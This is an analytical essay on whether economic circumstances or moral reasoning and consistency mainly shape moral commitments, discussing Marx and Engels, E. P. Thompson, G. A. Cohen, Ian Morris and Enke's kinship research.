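# Social circumstances and logical consistency as sources of moral commitments

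## What the question asks

A moral commitment is a moral belief or principle that a person or society holds and is disposed to act on, such as that slavery is wrong or that children owe their parents obedience. Such commitments differ between societies and have changed greatly over time, and historians, social scientists and philosophers disagree about what mainly determines them. Some point to how people make a living, the class they belong to and the institutions they grow up in. Others hold that moral principles should be consistent and universal, and that reasoning can lead people to accept such principles.

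Both views appeared in 1947, when UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, asked thinkers around the world about the philosophical basis of human rights. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018) reprints several of the sixty or so replies. Harold Laski, a British political scientist, wanted a new declaration of rights, but he traced the old ones to a Protestant middle class rising to power. Each earlier declaration, he wrote, gave special sanctity to the rights that some ruling class considered important to itself. Although these rights were worded as universal, they were not applied that way in practice. British trade unions won freedom of association only in 1871, and French ones only in 1884, apart from a short interval in 1848.

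Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who wrote the introduction to UNESCO's volume of replies, also believed in a common list of rights, and he reached that belief by argument. In a passage that the Acton Institute quotes, he reasons that if people are morally bound to do what fulfilling their destiny requires, they have a right to fulfil it, and therefore a right to the things they need for it. Social class plays no part in the argument. The Catholic Herald repeats his recollection that people of opposed ideologies had agreed on the list "providing we are not asked why". Even that agreement was narrower than some later readers supposed. The anthropologist Goodale, in *Letters to the Contrary*, his edition of the survey's papers, finds it implausible that the replies showed human rights to be universal.

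### Cause and validity

Laski was mostly answering the question of how people came to believe in these rights, while Maritain was answering the question of what makes it correct that people have them, so both could be right. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce treated these questions as one in his reply to UNESCO. He reasoned that rights are historical facts and not eternal claims because they vary from age to age. But the variation shows only that people have believed in different rights at different times, and some of them may have been mistaken.

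Two children are born in the same year. One grows up in a trade-union family in a mill town and comes to believe that workers and employers should have equal political rights. The other grows up on a landed estate and comes to believe that only property owners should vote. Upbringing explains both beliefs equally well. But the beliefs contradict each other, so unless moral truth varies with social position, at least one is wrong, and we can't tell which from how the children were raised. Similarly, a sound argument for equal political rights doesn't show that the child from the mill town, or anyone else, believed in them because of that argument.

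In *The Sources of Normativity*, the philosopher Korsgaard (1992) discusses Bernard Mandeville, an eighteenth-century satirist who wrote that politicians had invented virtue to keep people in line. She replies that showing that people invented a standard does not show that the standard is unreal. Explaining moral practices leaves open what she calls the normative question, which is what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. But she also objects that anyone who believed Mandeville's story would stop being committed to morality, since few people would give up their heart's desire for a politician's convenience. A causal story can therefore unsettle a belief, but to show that the belief is unjustified, someone has to add and separately defend a premise about which kinds of cause count against a belief.

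Part of the confusion comes from the word "morality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates a descriptive sense, the code that a society or group puts forward, from a normative sense, the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. An anthropologist using the descriptive sense will almost certainly deny that one morality applies to all human beings, and a philosopher using the normative sense may affirm it without yet disagreeing with the anthropologist.

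### Circumstances, consistency and universal validity

Material conditions are how a society produces what it lives on, who owns the means of production, and how wealth is distributed. Social structure is the lasting arrangement of classes, families, institutions and roles in which people live. The two overlap, since a class is defined both by the property its members own and by their schools, churches and marriages. But they can also vary separately. For example, two villages may grow the same crop on plots of the same size, while parents arrange marriages in one and young people choose their own spouses in the other.

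Social circumstances can change people's basic values, or change only what those values require in practice. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that some moral differences between societies may come from people applying the same values under different conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* reports an example from the psychologist Karl Duncker. He argued that when an Arctic community sanctions killing an aged parent to spare suffering, the act is not the same one that other societies condemn as murder, so the two sets of values need not conflict. Counting every difference in practice as a difference in principle would therefore overstate how much circumstances change people's values. Wong also gives the relativist's reply that this explanation does not cover disagreements over eating animals, the status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent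 person to save a hundred.

Consistency in ethics combines two requirements, one much stronger than the other. The weaker one, logical consistency, forbids contradictory judgments. A planter violates it if he believes that all slavery is wrong but that slavery on his own land is permissible. It is easy to satisfy, since a planter who thinks it wrong to enslave Christians but permissible to enslave everyone else does not contradict himself.

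Treating like cases alike is more demanding, because it requires the same judgment of two cases, whoever is involved, unless they differ in a relevant way. The planter now has to maintain that religion is a relevant difference. He also has to accept that if he lost his faith, it would be permissible for others to enslave him. A planter who accepts both claims still meets the requirement. Philosophers call this requirement universalizability, and Immanuel Kant built his test of moral principles around a related idea. Although Laski emphasized class, he relied on the requirement himself. He objected that "equality before the law" had meant little to the working class in most countries and still less to Black people in the American South, and that objection has force only if like cases call for like treatment.

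A principle is universally valid if it holds for everyone, whatever their society believes. Neither kind of consistency guarantees this. An officer corps might have a rule that an insulted officer must fight a duel. The officers might apply the rule evenly, to friends and to themselves, and hold no contradictory judgments about it, yet it may place no obligation on a farmer in another country, or even on the officers. Two societies can also each be consistent and live by opposed codes. Universal validity is also different from universal acceptance, since a principle might hold for everyone while most people reject it. Even acceptance by all rational people would not be enough to make a code a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they might all accept a code of prudence too, so a definition of morality needs something further, such as impartiality.

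Relativists make two separate claims. One is descriptive relativism, the claim that societies differ in their basic moral beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) states a strong version, in which the disagreements matter much more than any agreements.

Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a society or standpoint. On this view, the judgment "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another, and there is no fact about whether polygamy is simply wrong.

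A person can accept the descriptive claim and reject the metaethical one by holding that some societies are mistaken. The American Anthropological Association gave little attention to that possibility in its 1947 statement, which declared that standards and values "are relative to the culture from which they derive". The statement was part of the same dispute as Laski's and Maritain's. Goodale found a letter in which the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who drafted the statement, describes it as a revision of the text he had sent to UNESCO.

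### Three meanings of "determines more"

Someone who says that circumstances determine moral commitments more than reasoning does may be making a claim about differences, changes or conflicts. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the other two.

Slate Star Codex's *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that one of the two main factors on which nations' values vary correlates strongly with average national wealth. If wealth is the cause, which a correlation alone does not establish, it explains a good part of the difference in values between nations, but it might explain very little of the difference between two neighbours.

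A claim about why moral commitments change concerns what starts the change. The historian Ian Morris argues that cultures drift towards whatever form of organisation captures the most energy, and that people then come to regard that form as virtuous: hierarchy among farmers, democracy and individuality in societies that burn fossil fuels. Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*, summarise his theory as the view that technology drives moral values much more than moral philosophy does. Morris is more careful in the interview, where he denies that energy determines what kind of society people have and says that it sets the benefits and drawbacks of their decisions. That leaves room for a mixed history in which somebody starts a change by reasoning their way to a new moral idea, and economic life then explains whether the change lasts, because the idea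 spreads or dies out depending on how much it burdens the people who adopt it.

The remaining possibility is that one influence prevails when the two conflict. In *Moral*, the sociologist Lukes retells a case from Norbert Elias, who studied German manners and morals. In the later eighteenth century, the German middle class prized humanity and a morality meant to hold for everyone. By the late nineteenth, large parts of that class had adopted the aristocracy's code of honour, which ranked those ideals low. If Elias is right, social standing prevailed in this case. Such conflicts are informative because, when interest and argument favour the same thing, the outcome does not show which of them moved people. But they may be unusual, and an influence that loses every open conflict could still be responsible for most of what people believe.

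Dividing the influence on moral commitments into percentages for circumstances and reasoning makes sense only if the effects of the two add up, and they may not. The invented figures below give the share of villagers who believe that bondage is wrong in four groups of villages. The groups are alike except in whether wage labour has replaced bonded labour and whether campaigners have come through with an argument against bondage.

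| | Have not heard the argument | Have heard the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Bonded labour | 10% | 15% |
| Wage labour | 30% | 70% |

Together, the two changes raise the share from 10% to 70%, a gain of 60 percentage points, whichever comes first. If wage labour arrives first, it adds 20 points and the argument then adds 40, so the argument looks twice as important. In the reverse order, the argument adds 5 points and wage labour adds 55, so wage labour looks eleven times as important. Alone, wage labour would add 20 points and the argument 5. The other 35 points appear only when both causes are present, and there is no more reason to credit them to one than to the other. A statistician could average over the two orders and credit wage labour with 37.5 points and the argument with 22.5, but that split is a convention.

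The same figures also make it hard to say in general how much each cause contributes to differences between villages. In a region where every village has wage labour and only half have heard the argument, the argument accounts for the whole difference between villages, 30% against 70%. In a region where every village has heard the argument and only half have wage labour, the form of labour accounts for the whole difference, 15% against 70%. Yet villagers respond to the two causes in the same way in both regions. An investigator can sensibly ask how much effect one cause has while the other stays at a stated level.

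### Who has held the two positions

The view that morality follows social position is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which the sophist Thrasymachus says that justice is whatever serves the stronger. Lukes lists him as the first in a line of unmaskers that includes Mandeville, Karl Marx, Friedrich Engels and Friedrich Nietzsche. In the *Communist Manifesto* Marx and Engels wrote that the proletarian sees law, morality and religion as bourgeois prejudices with bourgeois interests behind them, and their theory, historical materialism, explains ideas ultimately by economic life. The sociologist William Graham Sumner argued in 1906 that, to the members of a society, "right" can only mean conformity to local custom. Most philosophers in the Western canon have held instead that moral claims are true or false whatever a community's norms are. Kant wrote that all politics must bend its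 knee before the right. Korsgaard places the twentieth-century American philosopher John Rawls in Kant's tradition, whose members find the authority of moral claims in the agent's own will, in laws that people are prepared to make for themselves. The two camps are not exact opposites, because Marx and Engels were mainly explaining moral beliefs while Kant and Rawls were mainly justifying moral principles, and a principle can bind people who never reasoned their way to it. Engels also thought some moralities were better than others, and he looked forward to a "really human morality" that would stand above class antagonisms.

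## How Marx and Engels explain morality by economic life

Marx and Engels never wrote a treatise on morality, so readers have to piece together their explanation of it from an abandoned manuscript, a short preface, a polemic and some letters. The early texts can leave the impression that economic life is the only cause of moral ideas. Engels corrected that impression in letters written after Marx's death, and in one of them he gave logical consistency a causal role of its own.

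### From production to moral ideas

In *The German Ideology*, a manuscript he wrote with Engels in 1845 and 1846, Marx begins with the fact that people must eat, drink and find shelter before they can do anything else. They therefore have to produce what they need, and how they produce it depends on the resources and methods already available to them. As production develops, people divide the work. Trade and manufacture separate from farming, the town separates from the country, and the interests of town and country come into conflict. For Marx, each stage in the division of labour is also a form of ownership, because it determines people's relation to the materials, the tools and the product. In the feudal countryside, the nobility held the land and serfs cultivated it. In the towns, craftsmen with a little capital employed journeymen and apprentices.

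A person's place in this arrangement gives him interests, though not always the ones an outsider would expect. In *Anti-Dühring*, his 1877 polemic against the German philosopher Eugen Dühring, Engels mentions the Prussian peasants whom the state freed from serfdom after its defeats of 1806 and 1807. Their lords no longer had to support them in illness and old age, and the peasants petitioned the king to leave them in servitude.

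Marx describes two ways that moral ideas grow out of economic relations. First, people form their ideas about how to treat one another from their actual dealings. Second, once a society can spare some members from manual work, it gains specialists in thinking, the first of whom were priests. These specialists come to believe that theology, philosophy and ethics develop independently of everything else. Marx replies that morality has no history of its own, and that people change their thinking as they change how they produce and trade.

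A later passage of *The German Ideology* claims that the ruling ideas of every period are the ideas of its ruling class. The class that owns the means of material production also controls the means of mental production, and the ideas of people who lack those means are generally subject to it. The passage gives the example of a country where the crown, the aristocracy and the bourgeoisie (the merchants, manufacturers and other owners of capital) are competing for power. The doctrine of the separation of powers prevails there, and people call it an eternal law.

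A class that wants to replace the present rulers has to present its own interest as everyone's, and its ideas as the only rational and universally valid ones. Marx did not regard this as simple fraud, because while the new class is still fighting the old one, its interest really is close to that of the other excluded classes. He noted in the margin that the illusion of a common interest is true in the beginning. This explains in economic terms why political movements present their principles as universal. But the explanation seems to work only if the people whom the rising class must win over care whether a principle holds for everyone. If they cared only about their own share, the class could just promise them that. Marx does not explain why they would care about the principle.

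The theory's standard vocabulary comes from Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. Marx calls the relations of production, roughly who owns what and who works for whom, the economic structure of society, or its base. A legal and political superstructure rises on this base, and "definite forms of social consciousness" correspond to it. Morality belongs among these forms. As technology and skill improve, the existing property relations eventually begin to hold production back, and a period of revolution follows. People become aware of this conflict through law, politics, religion and philosophy, and they fight it out in those terms. Marx warns historians against relying on the participants' own account of the conflict, just as one would not judge a person by his opinion of himself.

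### Three moralities and a commandment

Dühring held that moral principles do not depend on history and can have the same validity as mathematics. Engels replies in the chapter of *Anti-Dühring* on eternal truths that the most advanced countries of Europe contain three moralities at once: a Christian-feudal one inherited from the past, a modern bourgeois one, and a proletarian one that belongs to the future. Since the aristocracy, the bourgeoisie and the proletariat each have their own morality, he concludes that people derive their moral ideas, consciously or not, from the economic relations on which their class position is based.

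That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Engels names the moralities after the classes, so the two match partly by definition. He also divides Christian-feudal morality into Catholic and Protestant branches, each with many subdivisions, without suggesting that these divisions follow class lines. To show that class makes the difference, he would have to record people's class and moral beliefs separately, then compare people of different classes who share a church, a region and a type of schooling, but *Anti-Dühring* contains no such comparison.

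Engels anticipates another objection, that the three moralities have much in common and that this common part may be fixed for all time. He replies that they are three stages of one historical development, and that societies at similar economic stages must have more or less similar moralities. Every society with private ownership of movable property had to have the commandment "Thou shalt not steal". But in a society that had removed all motives for stealing, only lunatics would steal, and people would laugh at a preacher who solemnly proclaimed the commandment as an eternal truth.

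Engels's argument explains well why people teach the commandment, since there is little reason to teach a rule that nobody is tempted to break, but it is weaker as an argument that the commandment is not eternal. If one of Engels's lunatics walks off with a neighbour's coat, the neighbour may have the same complaint as before, even if this rarely happens. Engels could answer that in a society so well supplied, the neighbour can pick up another coat and has lost nothing. But then taking the coat no longer harms its owner as theft used to, and a believer in eternal principles can say, as Duncker did about the killing of aged parents, that the principle is the same and only the circumstances have changed.

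According to Engels, morality has always been class morality. It has either justified the rule of the dominant class or, once an oppressed class became powerful enough, expressed that class's indignation and future interests. He includes the second case to explain dissent, which would be puzzling if the rulers controlled everyone's ideas. He does not say how powerful a class has to be, though he cites as early claimants of equality the German peasants who rose against their lords in the 1520s and were defeated.

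### Taking the bourgeoisie at its word

Engels's most detailed account of a single moral idea is his history of equality. Dühring had derived equality from an imagined pair of people whose wills are entirely equal. Engels objects that two such people would have to lack all national, economic, religious and personal characteristics, and that a philosopher who starts from such abstractions fills them with the moral notions of his own society. He also points out that Dühring makes exceptions, first for children, then for people with something of the beast in them, and then for the superstitious and the perverse. Engels writes that these exceptions would have allowed a general who had massacred a Central Asian tribe in 1873 to defend himself on Dühring's principles.

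Engels's account of equal rights makes it easy to see how the needs of trade and manufacture could produce a moral idea. The Greeks and Romans would have thought it insane to give barbarians and slaves the same political status as citizens. But the growth of overseas commerce after the fifteenth century required owners of goods who could move freely and trade under equal laws. Manufacture required workers who were not bound to a guild or a lord and could contract with an employer as legal equals. Guild restrictions, local privileges and discriminatory duties stood in the way, so the bourgeoisie demanded equal rights.

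The economic explanation is harder to follow in the next stage. Engels writes that once the demand existed, it also had to be made for the peasants, who owed their lords unpaid labour. And because Europe consisted of many independent states at about the same level of development, people proclaimed freedom and equality as human rights. Engels could have said that manufacturers wanted the peasants as wage workers, but he does not, so the principle seems to have spread without an economic interest behind it. Even if it did, it stopped where a strong interest opposed it. Engels points out that the American constitution, which he calls the first to recognise the rights of man, also confirmed the slavery of Black people.

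Then the workers "took the bourgeoisie at its word". They argued that if equality was right in law and in the state, it was right in economic life too. Engels says that such demands were more or less correct inferences from the bourgeois demand, and that they stand or fall with it. The workers were arguing from consistency, asking their opponents to judge two cases alike or name a relevant difference. Their class position explains why they wanted the conclusion, and the rise of trade explains why the premise was available to them. But they would have had no such argument if the bourgeoisie had defended its interests without appealing to a general principle. Engels says that the argument served to stir up the workers, who already stood to gain from it, against the capitalists. He does not report that it persuaded any capitalists.

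### What "in the last instance" means

In 1890 Joseph Bloch, a correspondent in Berlin, asked whether Marx and Engels thought that economic life alone determined history. Engels's letter to J. Bloch calls that reading meaningless and absurd, and argues that production is decisive only "in the last instance". Constitutions, legal forms, philosophical theories and religious doctrines also influence historical struggles, and in many cases they largely determine their form. All these factors interact, and the economic movement finally prevails through an endless series of accidents.

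Engels conceded that economic causes do not explain everything. He thought they lay behind the rise of Prussia, but that it would be pedantic to claim that economic necessity made Brandenburg, rather than another small North German state, the great power of the region. Its involvement with Poland also mattered. He thought anyone who tried to explain the High German consonant shift by economic causes would look ridiculous. Engels also held that individual wills affect history. They pull in different directions, like forces acting on a single body, and each contributes to a result that nobody intended. He admitted that he and Marx were partly to blame for the misunderstanding, because they had stressed the economic factor against opponents who denied it altogether.

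Four years later, in a letter to Borgius, Engels compared the history of a field to a curve. He wrote that the further the field lies from the economy, the more accidents its history contains and the more the curve zigzags. But the longer the period and the wider the field, the closer the curve's axis comes to running parallel to the axis of economic development.

A theory with so many qualifications may be untestable. A moral code that changes along with the economy supports the theory, but one that does not can be explained as an accident or a delay. Qualifications can also make a claim more precise, as Engels's own example shows. Boyle's law relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and the physicist Regnault found that it fails for gases that pressure can liquefy, as they approach the point of liquefaction. Physicists then knew where to expect the law to fail. Engels names no comparable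 limit for his own theory, such as a number of years after which a moral code that still conflicted with the economy would count against it.

Engels's definitions make the theory even harder to test. In the Borgius letter he counts geography among the economic conditions, along with remnants of earlier economic stages that have survived through tradition or inertia. A moral rule that has outlived the economy it grew up in can then count as an effect of economic conditions. He also claims that if Napoleon had never existed, someone else would have taken his place, because the right man has always appeared as soon as he became necessary. But historians have no independent way to tell when a great man is necessary, so they could never identify a case where one was needed and failed to appear.

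Some of Marx and Engels's claims can still be tested. A society with private movable property and no rule against theft would refute Engels's claim about the commandment. Marx wrote that people could not abolish slavery without the steam engine and spinning machinery, and historians can check that against the dates. The zigzag picture implies that moral and economic change should match more closely over centuries than over decades, and more closely in property law than in philosophy. A close match over centuries would be weak evidence by itself, because almost any two things that grow slowly together will match. For instance, literacy rose over much of the same period as trade and might explain the spread of an idea equally well.

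### Why law has to be consistent

A month after the letter to Bloch, Engels discussed law in a letter to Conrad Schmidt. Once the division of labour has produced professional jurists, he writes, law becomes a field of its own. In a modern state it has to express the general economic situation, but it also has to be "free from glaring internal inconsistencies". As jurists remove these inconsistencies, they make the law a less and less faithful reflection of economic conditions.

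Suppose the mill owners of a town want the courts to hold workers to their contracts but want to be free to break those contracts themselves when trade is slow. A statute to that effect would reflect their interests exactly. But a jurist who has to fit it into a general law of contract will tend to write a rule that binds both parties, and sooner or later a mill owner will lose a case under it. The mill owners' power explains why the town's contract law usually suits them, but not the lost case, which results from the need to make the rule fit with the rest of the law.

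Engels's example is the Code Napoléon, the French civil code of 1804. He thought the code already distorted the pure and consistent conception of law held by the bourgeoisie of the French Revolution, and that the growing power of the working class was modifying that conception further every day. In his view, much of legal history repeats a cycle in which jurists try to remove the contradictions that arise when economic relations are turned directly into legal principles, and further economic development then upsets the system and creates new contradictions. English law let people leave their property to anyone they liked, while French law restricted them severely, and Engels thought it would be very hard to prove that this difference had only economic causes. Both rules affected the distribution of wealth, so the law also acted on the economy.

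Consistency therefore has a limited causal role in the materialist theory. Engels is writing about civil law, which jurists work to keep coherent, and no profession does the same for the moral beliefs of ordinary people. He also thinks jurists deceive themselves when they suppose they are reasoning from first principles. His account of philosophy is closer to the case of morality. He holds that philosophers in every age start from ideas they inherit, and that economic life determines, mostly indirectly, how they change those ideas. This is how he explains why eighteenth-century France, and later Germany, could lead in philosophy while their economies were backward.

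The English historian E. P. Thompson, who said he worked in the Marxist tradition, found another reason why law cannot simply follow the interests of the powerful. His book *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, in which Parliament extended the death penalty to deer stealing, tree cutting and other acts of rural rebellion. Cole (2001), in *An Unqualified Human Good*, explains that enclosure, the conversion of common land to private property, had restricted the rebels' traditional rights to hunt and forage. Cole adds that the act was named after the rebels' practice of blackening their faces as a disguise. Thompson called it "a bad law, drawn by bad legislators", and most of his book could serve as evidence that law is an instrument of class power.

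Thompson nevertheless ended the book by arguing that the law could not be only an instrument of class rule. An evidently partial and unjust law legitimises nothing, so it is of little use to a ruling class as ideology. To seem just, the law must follow its own logic and standards of equity, and sometimes actually be just. England's rulers were thus "prisoners of their own rhetoric". Thompson attributes the demand for consistency largely to the people the law governs, whereas Engels attributes it to the work of jurists. In extracts from the book in U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The rhetoric and the rules of a society*, Thompson remarks that people are not so stupid that the first man who puts on a wig will mystify them.

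Thompson's evidence is that the rules sometimes bound the rulers. Copyholders, tenants whose rights rested on the records of a manor, occasionally won in court if they could find money and a lawyer. The gentry needed the law to protect their own estates from the Crown, and they could not reserve its general principles for their own class. In the 1790s, reformers attacked the government in the language of John Locke and the jurist William Blackstone. According to Cole, Thompson thought that the rulers then had to choose between governing by force and submitting to their own rules, and that they submitted.

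This shows that consistency restrained the powerful at certain points, and Thompson claimed little more. The Black Act still passed, and enclosure went ahead. He thought that leading politicians' devotion to the law was largely humbug, and that where classes are grossly unequal the law's fairness is always partly a sham. Other Marxists would not grant even this much. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog quotes Nicos Poulantzas, a Marxist theorist of the state, who rejected the contrast between law and arbitrary power and regarded law as part of how every state organises violence. That may be true, but it does not explain why a court would find for a copyholder against a landlord.

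Thompson also raised a difficulty for the picture of base and superstructure. A farmer works a particular strip of land because he has a right to it, so the law is already present in the relations of production that are supposed to explain it. Marx called property relations a legal expression for the relations of production. One reply is to describe the base without mentioning rights, as the effective power that some people have over land, tools and other people's labour. The law can then be separate from this power and secure it.

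### Functional explanation and the missing mechanism

The philosopher G. A. Cohen adopted that solution in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the most rigorous modern version of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003), Cohen starts from the claim that the productive forces, including technology, skill and knowledge, tend to grow more powerful over time. On his account, their level of development explains a society's economic structure, which in turn explains its political and legal institutions and many of its moral and religious beliefs.

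Stated that simply, the theory seems circular. Marx and Engels say in the *Communist Manifesto* that the bourgeoisie cannot exist without constantly revolutionising the instruments of production, which suggests that capitalism explains the growth of the productive forces. Similarly, if laws and moral ideas hold an economic structure in place, they seem to explain it. Cohen's solution was functional explanation, which explains a thing by its tendency to have a certain effect. On this account, capitalism exists, when it does, because it develops the productive forces. Left Voice quotes his view that the superstructure has "the function of stabilizing the economic structure".

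If most workers in a mill town believe that a wage is fair if the worker agreed to it, there will be fewer strikes, and the mill owners' position will be safer. A critic of Marx could accept this claim about the belief's effects. The functional explanation adds that the belief is common in the town because it has these effects. It does not matter who first thought of it. On the Marxist view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people come up with all sorts of ideas for all sorts of reasons, but the ones that become widely accepted are those that hide or justify a society's flaws to the advantage of the dominant class.

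The social theorist Jon Elster objected to explaining a belief by its benefit to a class. A belief can benefit mill owners by accident, so the explanation has to show how the benefit causes the belief to persist. A purpose explains something when somebody has that purpose, but Marx did not believe that an agent guides history. According to a review of Elster's *Making Sense of Marx* in The New York Review of Books, he required explanations of social change to refer to the beliefs, motives and actions of individuals. Elster also complained that functional explanations are too easy to defend against counterexamples. When a government acts against the interests of capitalists, a determined Marxist can always say that it is protecting their long-run interests. He also thought Marx had never properly explained why the ruling ideas should be those of the ruling class.

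Cohen replied that people can know a functional explanation is true before they know how it works. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Even before Darwin, an atheist could reasonably have believed this, because so many features of animals suit the way they live. Ordinary causal explanations also leave out details. "The vase broke because someone dropped it" is a good explanation even from a person who knows nothing about the structure of porcelain.

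That is a fair answer to the claim that functional explanations are illegitimate without a mechanism, but it makes them depend entirely on the evidence. For economic structures, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the record "patchy at best", since some societies stagnated for long periods without a revolution. For moral ideas, the stability of class societies is weak evidence, since workers may think their position unfair and still put up with it because they have to earn a living, doubt that anything better is possible, or cannot organise.

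An obvious candidate for the missing mechanism is a version of Darwin's natural selection, in which people try out new arrangements and ideas more or less at random and the ones that work best survive. But natural selection depends so heavily on chance that it supports no long-range predictions, and Marx wanted to predict communism. This is a serious problem for his theory of history but a much smaller one for an explanation of moral beliefs, which does not need to predict where history is going. Philosophers still disagree about the whole approach. Schwartz (1993) argues that Elster's own demand for mechanisms provides a better basis for functional explanation than Cohen's account. Spectre's *Dilemmas of Analytical Marxism* (2023) attacks the assumption, central to Elster's position, that social phenomena reduce to the behaviour of individuals.

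Marx's writings suggest some mechanisms by which economic life could shape moral beliefs. The wealthy own the press, and people in a hard situation want beliefs that console them or justify their place in society. Thompson's argument suggests another mechanism, in which people accept only laws that seem fair to them, so the laws that last include some that restrain the powerful. Each can be checked without settling what is decisive in the last instance. If ownership of the press matters, for example, the mill town's belief about fair wages should weaken when the workers get their own newspaper, even if the mill and its owners stay the same.

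## Evidence that circumstances change moral values

Since Marx and Engels, historians and social scientists have looked for specific ways in which circumstances could change moral values. Some compare whole societies over thousands of years and argue that societies with unsuitable values lose out to others. Others look for values that suited people's ancestors and that families still pass on. A few studies have followed adults whose circumstances changed through no choice of their own. Studying longer periods lets researchers examine larger moral changes but makes it harder to isolate the cause. Many of the studies measured something close to moral values, such as trust or political opinions, which can change while people's moral beliefs stay the same.

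### Selection among societies

Cohen's functional explanations lacked a mechanism, and natural selection was the obvious candidate. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Morris (2015) applies it to values, which he regards as traits that help a group survive, given how it gets its energy. By energy he means fuel, animal feed and building materials as well as food. He estimates that foragers captured roughly 5,000 kilocalories per person per day, farming societies seldom more than 30,000, and Americans about 230,000 by the end of the twentieth century.

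In Morris's account, foragers live in small bands, prefer equality to most kinds of hierarchy and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farming needs a large workforce and a complicated division of labour, so farming societies do better if their members accept inequality and settle fewer quarrels by force. Fossil-fuel societies value equality again and tolerate even less violence than farming societies.

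This can happen without anyone noticing the connection. Suppose the people of one valley refuse to take orders, while their neighbours obey a chief who makes them dig irrigation canals. The neighbours will have more grain, more children and more soldiers, and after some generations most parents in the region will be teaching their children to respect chiefs. Pitetti (2017) quotes Morris's estimate that his scheme describes the values of probably 95 percent of all the people who have ever lived, in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a critical review of Morris's book.

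The classicist Richard Seaford, whose reply appears in the same book, thought classical Athens was too serious an exception to set aside. Morris answers that he is describing ideal types and that all scholarship simplifies. That is true, but historians still need to know what would count against the theory. Athens was a farming society in which male citizens governed themselves as equals and owned slaves, so it could serve as evidence for or against the claim that farmers value hierarchy. The Gulf monarchies are awkward cases today because they use as much energy per head as almost any country but are not democracies. Morris could reply that selection has not yet had time to work there, but then, like Engels, he would have to say how long a delay the theory allows.

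Even if every society fitted the scheme, there would be only three types to compare. Societies that burn fossil fuels also have mass schooling, big cities and low child mortality, and any of these might have made people value equality.

It is also hard to know what most people in the past believed, since people can put up with an arrangement they think unjust. Morris's example from his own life has a similar problem. On a research trip to Kenya as a graduate student, he and his companion were determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants, but they found they could not manage alone and hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris takes this as a case of values adjusting to a farming society. Pitetti objects that Kenya and England belong to the same global economy, and that Morris's life in England already depended on the labour of people in poor countries.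 Morris could also have hired the women and still thought such inequality was wrong. If he did change his mind, he learned from experience on a single trip, which is a different mechanism from the selection of societies over centuries.

Morris does not think all values change with the supply of energy. In *Each age gets the inequality it needs*, a lecture on hierarchy, Morris (2016) mentioned monkeys that demand equal wages for equal work, and in the book he treats a concern for fairness as common to all humans. On this view, energy affects what people think is fair, so some of the changes he describes may resemble Duncker's example, in which people apply the same value under different conditions. Korsgaard, who also replied to Morris in the book, asked whether people could keep their values if they accepted his explanation of them.

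In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell try to explain when people extend moral concern to outsiders. For most of human evolution, strangers could bring disease, compete for food or attack. Buchanan and Powell think that evolution therefore made people's moral outlook adjustable, so that those who live among signs of such threats tend to confine their concern to their own group, while those who live in safety are freer to widen it. They compare this wider concern to a luxury good.

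On their view, safety makes wider concern possible, but people also have to examine and revise the rules they inherited. Safety and reasoning would then work together, as wage labour and the campaigners' argument did in the invented villages, where much of the change appeared only when both were present. But concern for outsiders may itself make a country safer. A country whose citizens care about foreigners and minorities may keep the peace with its neighbours and build sewers in its poorest districts. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to study a danger that nobody's values caused, such as an earthquake or a drought.

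### Inherited ways of living

To find out how strongly a way of life affects what individuals think, researchers have to measure both. The economist Enke (2019), in *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, did so for kinship. He built a score from 0 to 1 out of six features in the Ethnographic Atlas, a collection of anthropologists' records on more than 1,200 pre-industrial peoples. A high score means tight kinship, in which people live in extended families, move in with one spouse's relatives when they marry, marry cousins, practise polygamy, trace descent through one parent's line and live in local clans.

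Enke expected tight kinship to go with what he calls communal values, such as loyalty and respect for authority, because people who depend on their relatives and rarely deal with strangers need rules that hold the group together. Those who trade with strangers need what he calls universal values, such as fairness and not doing harm, which protect everyone. He stresses that neither set makes a society more moral than the other.

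He uses "universal" to describe whom people care about, which has little to do with consistency. One item in the questionnaire he used is about whether people should be loyal to family members who have done something wrong. Someone who agrees, and thinks every other family should do the same, is applying one rule to everybody, so they satisfy universalizability even though their values are communal.

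Enke tested the idea on three kinds of data. For the pre-industrial peoples, he used a researcher's rating of how loyal people were to their local community, based on ethnographers' descriptions. For living people, he used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which visitors to a psychology website fill in. The table gives the difference in loyalty between the loosest and tightest kinship in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores are spread.

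| Groups compared | Number in simplest analysis | Difference, simplest analysis | Difference, most adjustments | Variation explained, simplest analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial peoples | 82 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 10% |
| Countries | 104 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 8% |
| People living in the same country, by country of birth | 285,647 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1% |

The rows are on different scales. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so 0.84 for countries may not reflect a larger change in people's beliefs than 0.45 for individuals. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.45 means that a typical person born where kinship was tightest values loyalty more than about two-thirds of people born where it was loosest do.

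The comparison of individuals best separates kinship from other causes. Two immigrants in Canada live under the same laws and in the same economy, so these cannot explain why one of them values loyalty more. But their countries of birth may differ in religion, wealth or recent wars as well as in kinship. Enke adjusts for characteristics of those countries such as dependence on farming, early forms of government and distance from the equator, but not for religion or present wealth. The sample is also unusual because it consists of people who chose to fill in an online questionnaire about morality.

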